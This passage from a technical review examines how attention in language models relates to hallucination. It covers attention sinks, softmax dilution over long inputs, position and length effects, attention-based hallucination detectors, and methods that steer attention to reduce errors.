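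To test whether a sink needs any content, Gu and colleagues trained small models in which every head had an extra learned key with a value vector of zeros. They counted a head as having a sink on a token or key if it received more than 0.3 of the head's attention weight on average. In an ordinary model, 18% of heads had a sink on the first token. In the model with the extra key, 73% of heads had a sink on that key and none had one on the first token. The two models predicted text equally well. When the researchers gave the extra value vector a large fixed size instead, the sinks moved back to the first token. The heads apparently needed a place to put weight without changing the result.

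They also trained a model with a sigmoid function in place of softmax. A sigmoid gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 regardless of the others, so a head can give every token a weight near 0. Sinks almost vanished, and the loss was slightly lower (3.70 compared with 3.73). When the researchers divided the sigmoid weights by their total so that they summed to one, sinks came back in 30% of heads. This is strong evidence that requiring the weights to sum to one is at least part of the cause of sinks.

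Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that shows how a model uses a sink. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, the head attends to the first token, which is the sink. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the first token the shortest, so the head's output is large when it attends to the apostrophe and very small when it attends to the sink.

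Barbero and colleagues argue that models need attention sinks to avoid *over-mixing*. Each layer mixes information between tokens, so their vectors can eventually become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to the sink leaves the vectors mostly unchanged. In one test, they changed "greatest" to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare and tracked how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. The change altered the vectors of other tokens much more when they had removed the marker at the start of the text.

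If sinks limit mixing, they should be more common in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and the results match both predictions. The first token received more than 0.8 of the attention weight in 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% in the largest model. In small models that Barbero and colleagues trained, sinks hardly formed with training texts of 128 tokens but became common with longer ones.

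Removing the start marker from a model that was always trained with it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 (perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900). A model trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first as its sink, and its loss was nearly the same with or without the marker. The large increase in the first model probably overstates the benefit of sinks, because that model was never trained on text without the marker.

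Barbero and colleagues consider sinks necessary for learning to use long contexts. The sigmoid models are evidence against this as a general claim, although the largest, with a billion parameters, did slightly worse than its softmax counterpart (a loss of 3.10 compared with 3.07). Gu and colleagues left open whether sinks improve performance on practical tasks. The two sets of results are compatible if a model needs some way to switch a head off and uses a sink to do so under softmax.

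A high weight on the first token is therefore normal for a head when the pattern that triggers it is absent. Wu and colleagues found that retrieval heads also put high weight there when a model made up an answer, which was a lapse because the text contained the evidence. Measuring average attention to a document can't distinguish these two cases.

### When repeated words turn into sinks

When asked to repeat one word over and over, some language models eventually start writing unrelated text. This is a pure case of incoherence, since the task involves no document or fact. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced this failure to the mechanism that creates attention sinks.

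In Llama-2, the heads in the first layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has none before it, so it can attend only to itself, which gives it a distinctive vector. Two neurons in an early feed-forward layer respond to that vector by adding a very large vector to the residual stream. Later heads then attend strongly to the first position.

A long run of one word disrupts the first step, because averaging a thousand identical value vectors gives the same vector. So late in a run of "poem", the first layer's result is almost the same as for a single "poem" at the start of a text. The words before the run affect this result at first, but their share of the weight shrinks as the run grows, and Yona and colleagues prove that the effect vanishes in the limit. The two neurons then activate on the repeated words as they would on a first token, so later heads have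 hundreds of sinks instead of one.

When the researchers switched off the two neurons, the large vectors disappeared from both the first token and the repeated ones. They then developed a milder repair that holds a sink neuron at its normal value at every token except the first. With this change, the model continued to repeat the word in their examples, though they don't give a success rate. Scores on five standard benchmarks changed by −1.8 to +1.0 points across three models.

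The failure took about 450 repetitions in Llama-1 and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B, and some words never caused it in Llama-2, so few users will run into it. Still, it is a rare case where researchers traced incoherent output to a specific error in attention and corrected it. The models gave too much weight to input tokens, and the correction reduced that weight.

### How weight thins out as a text grows

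In the repetition case, a few words at the start lose their share of the weight because so many others compete with them. The same dilution affects a relevant word in a long document. Suppose a text has n tokens, all but one of which have the score s, while the relevant token has the higher score s + Δ. Its weight is

e^(s+Δ) / (e^(s+Δ) + (n − 1)e^s) = e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

The common score s cancels out, so the relevant token's weight depends only on its lead Δ and the number of tokens n. The token keeps half the weight when e^Δ = n − 1, or Δ = ln(n − 1).

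| Tokens in the text | Weight on the relevant token if Δ = 5 | Δ needed for a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 11.5 |

If a relevant token's attention score exceeds the other tokens' scores by a fixed lead, its weight falls almost in inverse proportion to length once the text is long. But to keep that weight constant, a head only needs to increase the lead by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length. Dilution is a serious problem only for heads that can't produce a larger lead.

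In real inputs, the irrelevant tokens have different scores, and those that score closest to the relevant token take the most weight from it. If ordinary tokens score 5 below the relevant one (Δ = 5), a token that scores only 1 below it takes as much weight as about 55 ordinary tokens. A handful of passages on the same subject can therefore take more weight from the relevant token than several pages about something else.

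A token with a small attention weight can also affect the result more than its weight suggests. In the 10,000-token case, the other tokens share more than 98% of the weight. But if their value vectors have length 1 and point in random directions, they mostly cancel, and their weighted sum has a length of about 0.01. The relevant token contributes 0.015, so it is still the largest single influence on the result. In a 100-token text, the other tokens add up to about 0.04 and the relevant token contributes 0.60, which makes it much easier for later layers to pick out. Real value vectors probably cancel less well than random ones.

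### A limit on softmax

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove a general version of this result. Let δ be the difference between the highest score a head can give and the lowest. Then every weight α in a text of n tokens satisfies

e^(−δ)/n ≤ α ≤ e^δ/n

As long as δ stays fixed, all weights shrink towards zero as n grows. Their main theorem gives conditions under which δ can't grow without limit in a transformer. The inputs must come from a finite vocabulary, all the functions in the network must be continuous, and every head must attend to the whole text through softmax. The temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax, also can't be zero, because then the top token would get all the weight. Under these conditions, no head can put even 1% of its weight on any one token in a long enough text. The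 theorem doesn't apply to architectures that break one of the conditions, for example by restricting a head to nearby tokens.

The theorem doesn't specify whether that length is a few thousand tokens or more than anyone will ever use. Veličković and colleagues therefore measured δ on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B and 5.8 across those of Gemma 7B. A head with a δ of 5.7 can give at most about 7% of its weight to one token in a file of that length. The highest value in Gemma 2B was 14.8, which is enough in principle to keep half the weight on one token among more than two million. That head's top score may belong to a sink, so the head may not be good at finding evidence. Still, dilution affects a typical head at much shorter lengths than it affects the sharpest ones, which is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that a small minority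 of heads can copy a sentence out of 50,000 tokens.

In another experiment, Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. Accuracy fell from 98.6% with 16 items to 70.1% with 512 and 12.4% with 16,384, while the weights became more and more even. Dilution was only part of the cause, because in a larger set the wrong item is also more likely to get the highest score, and sharper weights then make the error worse. Lowering the temperature when the weights were spread out raised accuracy with 512 items only to 72.5%. These larger sets were far beyond the training length, and a model trained on long texts can learn to give the right item a larger lead in score.

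### Where the answer sits

Accuracy depends on where the answer is in the input, not only on the input's length, so dilution alone cannot explain it. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) made this effect widely known. According to the summary in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), the researchers placed a document with the answer at different points among documents that did not contain it. They also asked models to look up one entry in a long list of keys and values. Models were most accurate when the answer was near the beginning or the end and least accurate when it was in the middle, and no model did equally well at every position.

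The pattern was less clear a year later. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests for long inputs, extended the experiment to 128,000 tokens and six answer positions. Models generally did best when the answer was near the end. On long inputs, many did better when the answer was in the middle than at the start, although some, such as Llama-3, still tended to favour the start.

Training seems to explain part of the effect. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) suggests that ordinary training on long texts doesn't teach a model that any position can hold crucial information. To test this, the researchers trained Mistral-7B further on artificial questions about texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, where the answer depended on segments of about 128 tokens. They report that the resulting model lost much less information in the middle of long texts. The architecture was the same, so softmax can't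 have made the original weakness unavoidable at these lengths. All of these results come from 2023 and 2024 models, and the strength of the effect may be quite different in 2026 models.

### Length without distraction

Long inputs can also lower accuracy even when the model can find the evidence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted unrelated essays between the evidence and the question in short problems. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as without the essays. Its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%.

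An even simpler task was to add three variables from a list of 50 with their values. With about 7,000 tokens of input, Llama's accuracy fell by 59% from an initial 96%, while its recitation score fell by 8%.

The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell. One example defines x1 as 100, x2 as equal to x1, and x3 as x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model correctly worked out that x2 is 100, but then contradicted itself by writing that it didn't have the value of x2 and couldn't solve the problem.

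Spaces carry almost no meaning, so this test rules out distraction by content. It does not rule out dilution, because spaces still compete for attention weight. In another experiment, the researchers masked all the filler, which left the same tokens visible as in the short version. Accuracy fell by a similar amount. Neither distraction nor dilution can explain this drop, because the masked tokens had no weight. The remaining difference was the distance between the evidence and the question. Attention could still be the cause, since position affects the scores, and a head may match a query and a key less well when they are 30,000 places apart.

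Accuracy also fell when the evidence came directly before the question, so distance isn't the whole explanation either. Any visible filler would still have competed for attention weight. Each test removes one possible cause, and the similar results suggest that the drop has several causes.

The word "perfect" in the paper's title may also be too strong. The recitation test shows that a model can copy the evidence when asked, but not that the same heads attend to the right words while the model solves the problem. Some of the loss could still be a failure of attention of the kind premise 3 describes.

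Two of the three commercial models that Du and colleagues tested, GPT-4o and Gemini, were less sensitive to length. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 point on the multiple-choice problems. Gemini gained 6.2 points on mathematics and lost 3.9 on the multiple-choice problems. Neither had trouble adding the variables. The paper's headline range, a drop of 13.9% to 85%, doesn't describe these two models. The third model, Claude 3.5, lost only 6 points on mathematics but 67.6 on the multiple-choice problems, far more than Llama lost with the essays. Its figures for the other two tasks are identical, which is probably a copying error.

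As a remedy, Du and colleagues had the model recite the relevant evidence, then answer from a new, shorter prompt. This raised GPT-4o's results on RULER, a benchmark for long inputs, by up to 4%. Like the passage selection that Zhang and colleagues tested, this method does not change the attention mechanism. A shorter prompt has fewer competing tokens and puts the evidence close to the question, so it helps whether the errors came from competing tokens or from distance.

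## Attention patterns while a model hallucinates

In the needle test, made-up answers coincided with lapses of attention in the retrieval heads. Premise 4 requires the same of hallucinations in ordinary summaries and answers. Researchers mostly test this by building detectors. They record the attention weights while a model writes, label the hallucinated parts of the text, and train a classifier to recognise them from the weights alone. If the classifier works on new text, the weights differ when the model hallucinates.

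### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, suspected that a model strays from a document when it attends too much to what it has already written. For each head at each step, they calculate the *lookback ratio*:

lookback ratio = C / (C + N)

C is the head's average weight per prompt token, and N is its average weight per token generated so far. A head that spreads its weight evenly over all these tokens has a ratio of 0.5.

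The ratio differs from context share because it also depends on the length of the output. Suppose a head always puts 60% of its weight on a prompt of 100 tokens, so that C is 0.006. After 20 output tokens, the other 40% gives an N of 0.02 and a ratio of 0.23. After 80 output tokens, N is 0.005 and the ratio is 0.55. The increase suggests that the head is attending more to the document, although it still divides its weight in the same way. The prompt also includes the first token, which is the usual attention sink, so an idle head can have a high ratio without attending to the document.

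Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so it produces 1,024 ratios at every step. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratio over a stretch of text and give the averages to a logistic regression classifier. The classifier multiplies each average by a learned coefficient, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the text is faithful to the document.

For training data, they had the model summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions. Each question came with three documents, and only the middle one contained the answer. GPT-4o found hallucinations in about half of the summaries and a third of the answers, and marked the hallucinated phrases. The researchers then trained the detector on one task and tested it on the other, first using the marked spans and then using every window of eight tokens. They compared the results with those of a classifier that reads the residual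 stream after layer 28. The table gives the AUROC.

| Detector and training task | Spans, same task | Spans, new task | Windows, same task | Windows, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios, questions | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Lookback ratios, summaries | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Residual stream, questions | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Residual stream, summaries | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

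Testing the detector on windows is more realistic than testing it on spans, because nobody marks the spans in advance while a model is writing. On a new task, the detector does much worse on windows than on spans. Windows are harder because a single hallucinated token makes the whole window count as hallucinated, but the detector does well on windows from the task it was trained on, so most of the drop in performance comes from changing the task.

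The marked spans may also have been easier to classify because the hallucinated and clean ones differed in length and position. The hallucinated spans were phrases GPT-4o had picked out, while a clean span could be an entire response or everything before the first error. The lookback ratio changes with position even when a head's behaviour stays the same.

The result depends on many heads. The 10 heads with the largest coefficients gave an AUROC of 0.71 and 0.79 on the new tasks, and about 100 heads were needed to come close to the full set's performance. Some coefficients were negative, so for those heads less attention to the prompt counted as a sign of faithful text. The 100 most negative heads alone reached 0.74 and 0.73, almost as much as the 100 most positive. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the negative heads keep the output consistent with itself, which requires attending to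 text the model has already generated. If so, pushing every head towards the document could make a model less coherent.

### Choosing better text without changing attention

Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to guide what the model writes. The model writes eight candidate chunks of eight tokens each. The method scores each chunk from the attention weights recorded while the model wrote it, keeps the best one and repeats. It scores chunks rather than single tokens because the attention weights at a given step are the same whichever token the model then picks.

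The detector was trained on summaries of one set of news articles and used to guide summaries of another, XSum. Of 1,000 XSum summaries, the share that were accurate rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. On the question-answering task, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 74.2%. Classifiers that read the residual stream chose among eight chunks in the same way but did not improve the summaries, of which 47.5% to 48.9% were accurate. The gain on XSum therefore did not come simply from having more candidates.

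This shows that the signal is useful, but not that more focus on the input helps, because the method never changes the attention weights. A chunk that repeats the document's wording may be more accurate and also draw more attention to the document. An *entailment model*, which judges from the text alone whether one passage supports another, chose chunks just as well, scoring 59.0% on XSum and 74.2% on the questions. It was trained on about 731,000 examples, compared with 1,000 summaries for the attention detector, so the attention weights seem to provide information that is also available in the text but takes far less training data to use.

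### Measuring the share on the passage

In *AggTruth*, Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) replaced the lookback ratio with a measure close to context share. They summed each head's attention weight on the supplied passage, excluding the instructions and the question. They tested this and three related measures on eight-token windows in four models.

In Llama-2-7B, the simple sum was more reliable than the lookback ratio. After training on summaries, the sum reached an AUROC of 0.72 and 0.66 on two sets of questions, while the retrained Lookback Lens fell to 0.52 on both. The comparison slightly favours the sum, because its heads were selected with whichever procedure gave the best results on the test sets. In the opposite direction, from questions to summaries, the sum's AUROC on XSum was only 0.58 with all heads, instead of 0.67. Across the four models, the recommended measures scored between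 0.61 and 0.85 on new tasks.

Matys and colleagues also compared faithful and hallucinated text one head at a time. In most models and datasets, heads tended to put more weight on the passage when the text was faithful, and in some datasets almost every head did. This directly supports premise 4. The comparison also casts doubt on the idea that Llama-2's negative heads need to attend to the output. The researchers found that many heads' measurements rise and fall together, so a logistic regression can give one head a negative coefficient merely to correct for another.

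Context share also changes with length, because a longer output dilutes the weight on the passage. A head that attends evenly to all tokens puts 83% of its weight on a 100-token passage after 20 output tokens, and 56% after 80. Matys and colleagues therefore suggest adding the passage's share of the total text as an input to the classifier. This lets the classifier correct for the dilution, but the added input also indicates how far into the response the window is.

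### Signatures that differ between models

*Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on two sets of questions and found no single pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, attention was more diffuse (higher entropy) when the answer was hallucinated. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, entropy hardly changed, but most heads put more weight on the current token itself when the answer was wrong, especially in later layers. In Llama and Mistral, the weight on the current token mostly fell, though less clearly.

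A rule such as "concentrated attention means a reliable answer" would therefore work for some models and not for others. Jalilifard and colleagues attribute both patterns to what they call impaired context sharing. A token gets little information from the rest of the text if it attends mainly to itself, and only an indistinct average if it attends to everything.

But the tests supplied no document, so the model had to answer from stored knowledge. TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and the other set has 3,610 questions that people typed into Google. The errors were factual hallucinations, and no attention head could have found the correct answer in the prompt. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a model neglects a document it is given.

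Jalilifard and colleagues tested a detector that treats attention as a graph, with tokens as nodes and attention weights as link strengths. It gives a linear classifier a summary of how widely tokens share attention in each head, along with the head's entropy. An earlier detector by Binkowski and colleagues uses eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix, which summarise how well connected the graph is. The new detector had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.85, compared with 0.73 to 0.84 for the earlier one. A third method, which does not use attention patterns and instead measures how much several answers to the same question vary, did better than the new detector in a few cases, all with Mistral.

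Even in models with the same layout, heads in the same position can behave differently. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva et al., 2026) compares Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. Asked to describe a restaurant from a data record, both models wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday, although the record showed it closed on Monday. At the word "Sunday", one Llama-2 head had a lookback ratio near the maximum, while the Mistral head in the same position had a ratio near zero. Across 104 words that both models hallucinated, the correlation between heads in matching positions averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

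Bar-Shalom and colleagues designed their detector, LEMON, to give the same score regardless of how the heads within a layer are ordered. The best version applies the same small network to each head and then combines the results. They trained it on labelled responses from five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each of the six had been the test model. The tasks were describing businesses from data, answering questions and summarising.

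| Detector | Average AUROC on an unseen model |
|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.515 |
| Lookback ratios after matching heads between models | 0.571 |
| Token probabilities alone, without LEMON | 0.598 |
| LEMON without attention weights | 0.645 |
| LEMON without token probabilities | 0.656 |
| Full LEMON | 0.694 |

The lookback detector was close to chance on an unseen model, while LEMON's signal carried over. However, attention added only about 0.05 to LEMON's score, which was already 0.645 using only the probability the model had assigned to each token it wrote.

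Bar-Shalom and colleagues then applied the detectors to ten other models that answered questions without a document. The average AUROC was about 0.68, almost the same as before, although each model had only about 50 to 100 test answers. Detectors trained on contextual hallucinations worked about as well on factual ones, so they may partly respond to something more general than whether a model uses a document, such as the model's uncertainty.

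### A signal in the residual stream

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, looked for the signal in the residual stream instead. In their detector, a second language model, the observer, reads a document followed by a sentence that may or may not be faithful to it. A linear probe, similar to those of Lu and colleagues, then classifies the sentence using the observer's residual stream vector at the final full stop.

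With Gemma-2-9B as the observer, the probe had an F1 score of 0.97 on XSum and 0.99 on another set of news summaries, 5 to 8 points above Lookback Lens. The probe scored 0.75 and Lookback Lens 0.48 on ContraTales, a set of short stories whose last sentence may contradict an earlier one, such as a bald man going for a haircut.

To see which parts of the observer produced the signal, O'Neill and colleagues estimated how much each head and feed-forward layer raised or lowered the probe's score. The heads' contributions fluctuated around zero, and the most important heads differed between datasets. The feed-forward layers showed a stable pattern on all three datasets. Layers 7 and 8 pushed the score towards "hallucinated", and layer 9 pushed it back. O'Neill and colleagues call these layers late, but they are late only relative to the probe, which reads layer 10 of a 42-layer model.

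Attention could still play a role. The vector at the full stop can reflect a conflict with the document only if attention has moved information from the document to the last sentence. The feed-forward layers may then detect the mismatch. Different heads could move this information in different texts, which would leave no consistent pattern across datasets.

The comparison with Lookback Lens was also not quite fair. The observer's attention weights came from reading sentences that other models, mainly GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini, had written, whereas Chuang and colleagues used the attention weights of the model that made the error. The instructions for writing hallucinated sentences differed from those for faithful ones, so the two groups may differ in style. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the detector look better than it would be on naturally occurring errors.

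When they ran the probe over a million pieces of unrelated text, the lowest scores, which should mean the least hallucination, consistently went to text that repeated itself. The probe may therefore partly measure whether a sentence repeats earlier text. This interpretation fits a second experiment, in which they added the probe's direction, with a positive or negative sign, to the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B as it started to write a summary. Steering strongly away from hallucination left hallucinations in 35% of summaries but produced repetition in 84%. Steering strongly toward it produced hallucinations in 86% and repetition in fewer than 5%, so at these extremes, summaries had fewer contextual hallucinations but more incoherence, or the reverse.

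### Length, difficulty and labels

Attention may differ between good and bad answers for reasons unrelated to focus, most obviously length. If each sentence independently has a 10% chance of containing an error, a one-sentence response is wrong 10% of the time and a ten-sentence response 65% of the time. For one model in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, the hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that length alone often detects hallucinations at least as well as more sophisticated methods.

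Every attention measure in this section can also change with text length. Entropy can rise in longer text because attention can spread over more tokens. Equal weights on 50 tokens have an entropy of 5.6 bits, and equal weights on 200 tokens have 7.6. If Llama's and Mistral's wrong answers were longer than their right ones, the models' attention would look more diffuse for that reason alone. Jalilifard and colleagues describe their features as independent of response length, but they fix only the number of features, and the values can still vary with length.

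Researchers can check whether a hallucination detector is merely tracking response length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorted responses by length and scored its detector separately on each quarter. The hallucination rate rose from 45% in the shortest quarter to 70% in the longest, but AUROC stayed at about 0.96 to 0.98 within each quarter, so length can't explain that detector's success. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested whether a confidence score based on an answer's first token merely tracked the answer's length. After a statistical correction for whether the answer was right, the score's correlation with length nearly disappeared on one set of questions but remained at about −0.17 for two of three models on another.

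Question difficulty is harder to control for. If a model never learned who won an obscure local election, it will probably answer wrongly, and its attention heads may have nothing useful to attend to. The missing knowledge then explains both the error and the unusual attention. Jalilifard and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish impaired context sharing from gaps in knowledge or ordinary attention sinks. A fairer test would sample several answers to the *same* question and compare attention in the right and wrong ones.

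The labels also come mostly from other models. Chuang and colleagues report that people agreed with GPT-4o on 97% of summaries, but they saw its verdict before giving their own. Matys and colleagues had an expert annotate 75 samples and found that agreement with GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Jalilifard and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels were right for 87% to 92% of a sample, depending on which model had answered.

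Random labelling errors make a detector look worse than it is, but systematic errors can make it look better. This could happen if GPT-4o tends to reject loose paraphrases and a model attends less to the document when it paraphrases. The XSum result could be inflated in this way, because GPT-4o judged the guided summaries with the same prompt used to label the detector's training data.

### Cause or consequence

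Even with perfect labels and answers of equal length and difficulty, it would be uncertain whether a lapse of attention caused an error, because an error can also change attention. Suppose the model in the earlier bridge example writes "The bridge opened in 1947, when the mayor" instead of giving the correct year, 1932. Nothing in the report matches this claim, so heads that would normally keep copying from the report may shift their weight to the model's own words or to the sink.

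A detector that averages over eight tokens would register that shift even if attention had been normal when the model chose "1947". Matys and colleagues go further and describe each token by the attention weights from the *next* step, after the model has written it. This is sensible for detection but makes the result less informative about causes. To show that a lapse in attention preceded the error, researchers would have to compare attention at the step that produced the first wrong token, before the mistake could influence it.

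The detectors show that attention patterns differ, on average, between hallucinated and faithful text, and by enough to be useful. For documents, there is also some evidence that heads put less weight on the passage when a model hallucinates. This supports a weak version of premise 4, but the premise as stated concerns *relevant* tokens, and neither the lookback ratio nor context share distinguishes the sentence with the answer from the rest of the passage. Sun and colleagues did check individual passages, and in most of their cases the model had attended to the right one.

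## Changing attention in a trained language model

Premise 5 is that correcting the attention weights reduces errors without doing other harm. The most direct test is *attention steering*, in which researchers change a trained model's attention while it generates text, without updating its parameters, and check whether the output improves.

### Where researchers can intervene

Researchers can remove unwanted tokens from the input so that they receive no attention weight. They can also change a head's attention scores before softmax or its attention weights afterwards. Or they can leave the attention weights unchanged and scale the head's output, as AARF does.

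Adding b to a token's score multiplies its term in the softmax by e^b. If every token in the supplied context gets this bias, a context share of p becomes

new share = p × e^b / (p × e^b + 1 − p)

Adding a bias b to the context's attention scores before softmax multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^b, where p is the context's share of a head's attention. If p is 0.20, the odds are 0.25. A bias of 1 raises the odds to 0.68 and p to about 0.40, and a bias of 2 raises p to 0.65. Multiplying the context's weights by e^b after softmax and rescaling all the weights to sum to one gives the same result.

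The bias doesn't change the ratios between context tokens. In the earlier bridge example, Head A put 0.90 of its weight on "2011" and 0.02 on "1932". A bias of 1 would raise the head's context share from 0.97 to 0.99 and leave the weight on "1932" at 0.02. The bias can help a head that attends too much to the model's own output, but not one that attends to the wrong part of the document.

### Highlighting part of the prompt

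*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduces PASTA, a method that lets a user mark part of a prompt for emphasis. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weights on all unmarked tokens by 0.01, then rescales all the weights so they sum to 1. This is the same as adding 4.6 to the scores of the marked tokens, and it raises a marked phrase from 1% of a head's weight to about 50%.

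To select the heads, they steered each one separately on 1,000 training examples from each of four tasks and kept those that ranked high on every task. In LLaMA-7B, this left between 25 and 86 of 1,024 heads. In the first two tasks, the model received a biography followed by a marked instruction. One instruction was to state the person's occupation in JSON (a format that programs can read), and the other was to replace "she" and "he" with "they". The third task asked for the person's occupation and marked the biography's first sentence, which mentions it. The fourth gave an old fact and a new one, such as that someone used to play basketball and now plays baseball, and marked the new one. The table shows LLaMA-7B's accuracy in percent.

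| Measure | Unchanged | Three worked examples in the prompt | PASTA, heads chosen on the other tasks | PASTA, heads chosen on all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 60.0 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 96.6 |
| Valid JSON with the right occupation | 54.9 | 73.6 | 49.1 | 85.1 |
| Pronouns changed | 71.8 | 59.1 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
| Right occupation | 87.4 | 88.8 | 93.5 | 95.3 |
| New fact more probable than old | 58.5 | 87.5 | 98.8 | 99.6 |

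The last row is strong evidence that more weight on the right tokens can change an answer. The new fact was in the unchanged model's prompt, yet the model favored it only slightly more often than chance. But PASTA requires someone to mark the relevant sentence, which is often the hard part in ordinary use.

The paper's main result, a gain of 22 points over worked examples, comes from attention heads chosen partly on the test task. With heads chosen on the other tasks, the average gain was about 12 points. Three of the four tasks use the same collection of biographies, so even the other tasks were fairly similar.

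Highlighting also did some harm. With heads chosen on the other tasks, LLaMA-7B produced more valid JSON but put the right occupation in it less often than before. In GPT-J, a model from 2021, heads chosen on all four tasks raised valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5%, while valid JSON with the right occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. GPT-J followed the marked instruction better but used the biography less accurately, and any attention weight added to the instruction has to come from other tokens.

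Steering every head made LLaMA-7B worse at the JSON task than no steering. Zhang, Singh and colleagues think that steering every head amplifies the marked text too much, at the expense of other essential information. Attention sinks may also contribute, because PASTA cuts the weight that idle heads put on the first token by the same factor of 100, so those heads have to copy something from the marked text.

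For three of the tasks, the PASTA paper measured fluency by the variety of two-word and three-word sequences and filtered out results that scored too low. This catches loops but not contradictions or loss of topic. A later paper, *Attention Speaks Volumes* (2024), compares PASTA with a rival method for reducing bias and suggests that PASTA's fixed set of heads can't fully adapt to each prompt. That fits Lin and colleagues' finding that the heads that copy from a document change from step to step.

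### Steering only when an error seems likely

PASTA steers attention at every step, whether or not the model is about to make a mistake. A hallucination detector could limit steering to the steps where a hallucination is likely. Lookback Lens used its detector only to choose among candidate texts, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing*, use one to edit the attention weights. Their method, GAME, flags attention patterns likely to lead to hallucinations, then uses gradients to find "edit directions" and redistributes attention weight along them.

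Wang's preprint claims a 10% reduction in hallucinations on XSum and a sevenfold speed-up over the best competing methods. The published abstract gives neither figure. Any flaw in GAME's classifier also affects its edits. If the classifier responds partly to text length or token position, an edit could improve the classifier's output without making the summary more faithful.

Sahay, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*, add a bias to the scores instead. While the model generates text, their method repeats these steps:

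1. For each head, it computes the logarithm of the odds of its context share. For a share of 0.20, this is ln 0.25, or about −1.39. Adding b to the context's scores raises this number by exactly b.
2. A classifier estimates the risk of a hallucination from the average, the spread and the trend of these numbers over the last 4, 8 and 16 tokens.
3. A controller similar to the one in a thermostat increases the strength of the intervention while the risk stays above a threshold, and reduces it when the risk falls.
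4. At the next token, up to 16 heads in each layer of the model's upper half get a bias towards the context.

Across four benchmarks and four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the hallucination rate fell by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points, with the smallest reduction on XSum.

It is hard to tell how much of this reduction came from better focus. In the published settings, the selected heads in a layer split a total strength of at most 1, so with 16 heads the average bias is at most about 0.06. That would raise a context share of 0.20 only to 0.21. Many such small increases could add up, but a comparison with randomly chosen heads would help show whether the targeting matters. Sahay and colleagues list that comparison among their baselines but give no results for it.

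The algorithm's choice of heads also doesn't match the abstract, which describes the targets as heads that underuse the context. The algorithm favours heads that were important to the classifier and, to a lesser extent, heads whose share of attention on the context is already above average for their layer. The context includes the first token, so part of the bias may go to an attention sink.

The steered models reused more wording from the context, with the overlap rising by 0.04 to 0.12. This could explain some of the improvement, because *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that responses that copy more from the context tend to contain fewer hallucinations. Sahay and colleagues intended the risk threshold to preserve fluency, but they report no fluency scores.

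### Making attention in early layers more local

"Better focus" means something different in *ART* (Luo, Quan and colleagues, 2026). This method changes only the first two layers, where some heads spread their weight almost evenly over the whole text and others attend mainly to neighbouring tokens. Luo and colleagues suspected that the even spread contributes to hallucinations. They measure how far each head is from even attention:

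m = average of max(A/U, U/A) over all pairs of tokens

A is the head's weight from one token to another, and U is the weight if the head attended evenly to all available tokens. At the fourth token of a text, U is 0.25. Four weights of 0.25 give an average of 1, while weights of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.97 give about 20. In each of the two layers, ART takes the 10% of heads with the lowest m and replaces their attention weights with those of the heads with the highest m. In a model with 32 heads per layer, this changes six heads across the two layers. The changed heads keep their own value matrices, so they copy the same kind of information as before but from different tokens.

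ART isn't designed to raise context share and may lower it, because when the model is well into its answer, most neighbouring tokens are part of its own output. Also, m measures the unevenness of attention rather than distance, so a head that concentrated on a far-away token would count as local too.

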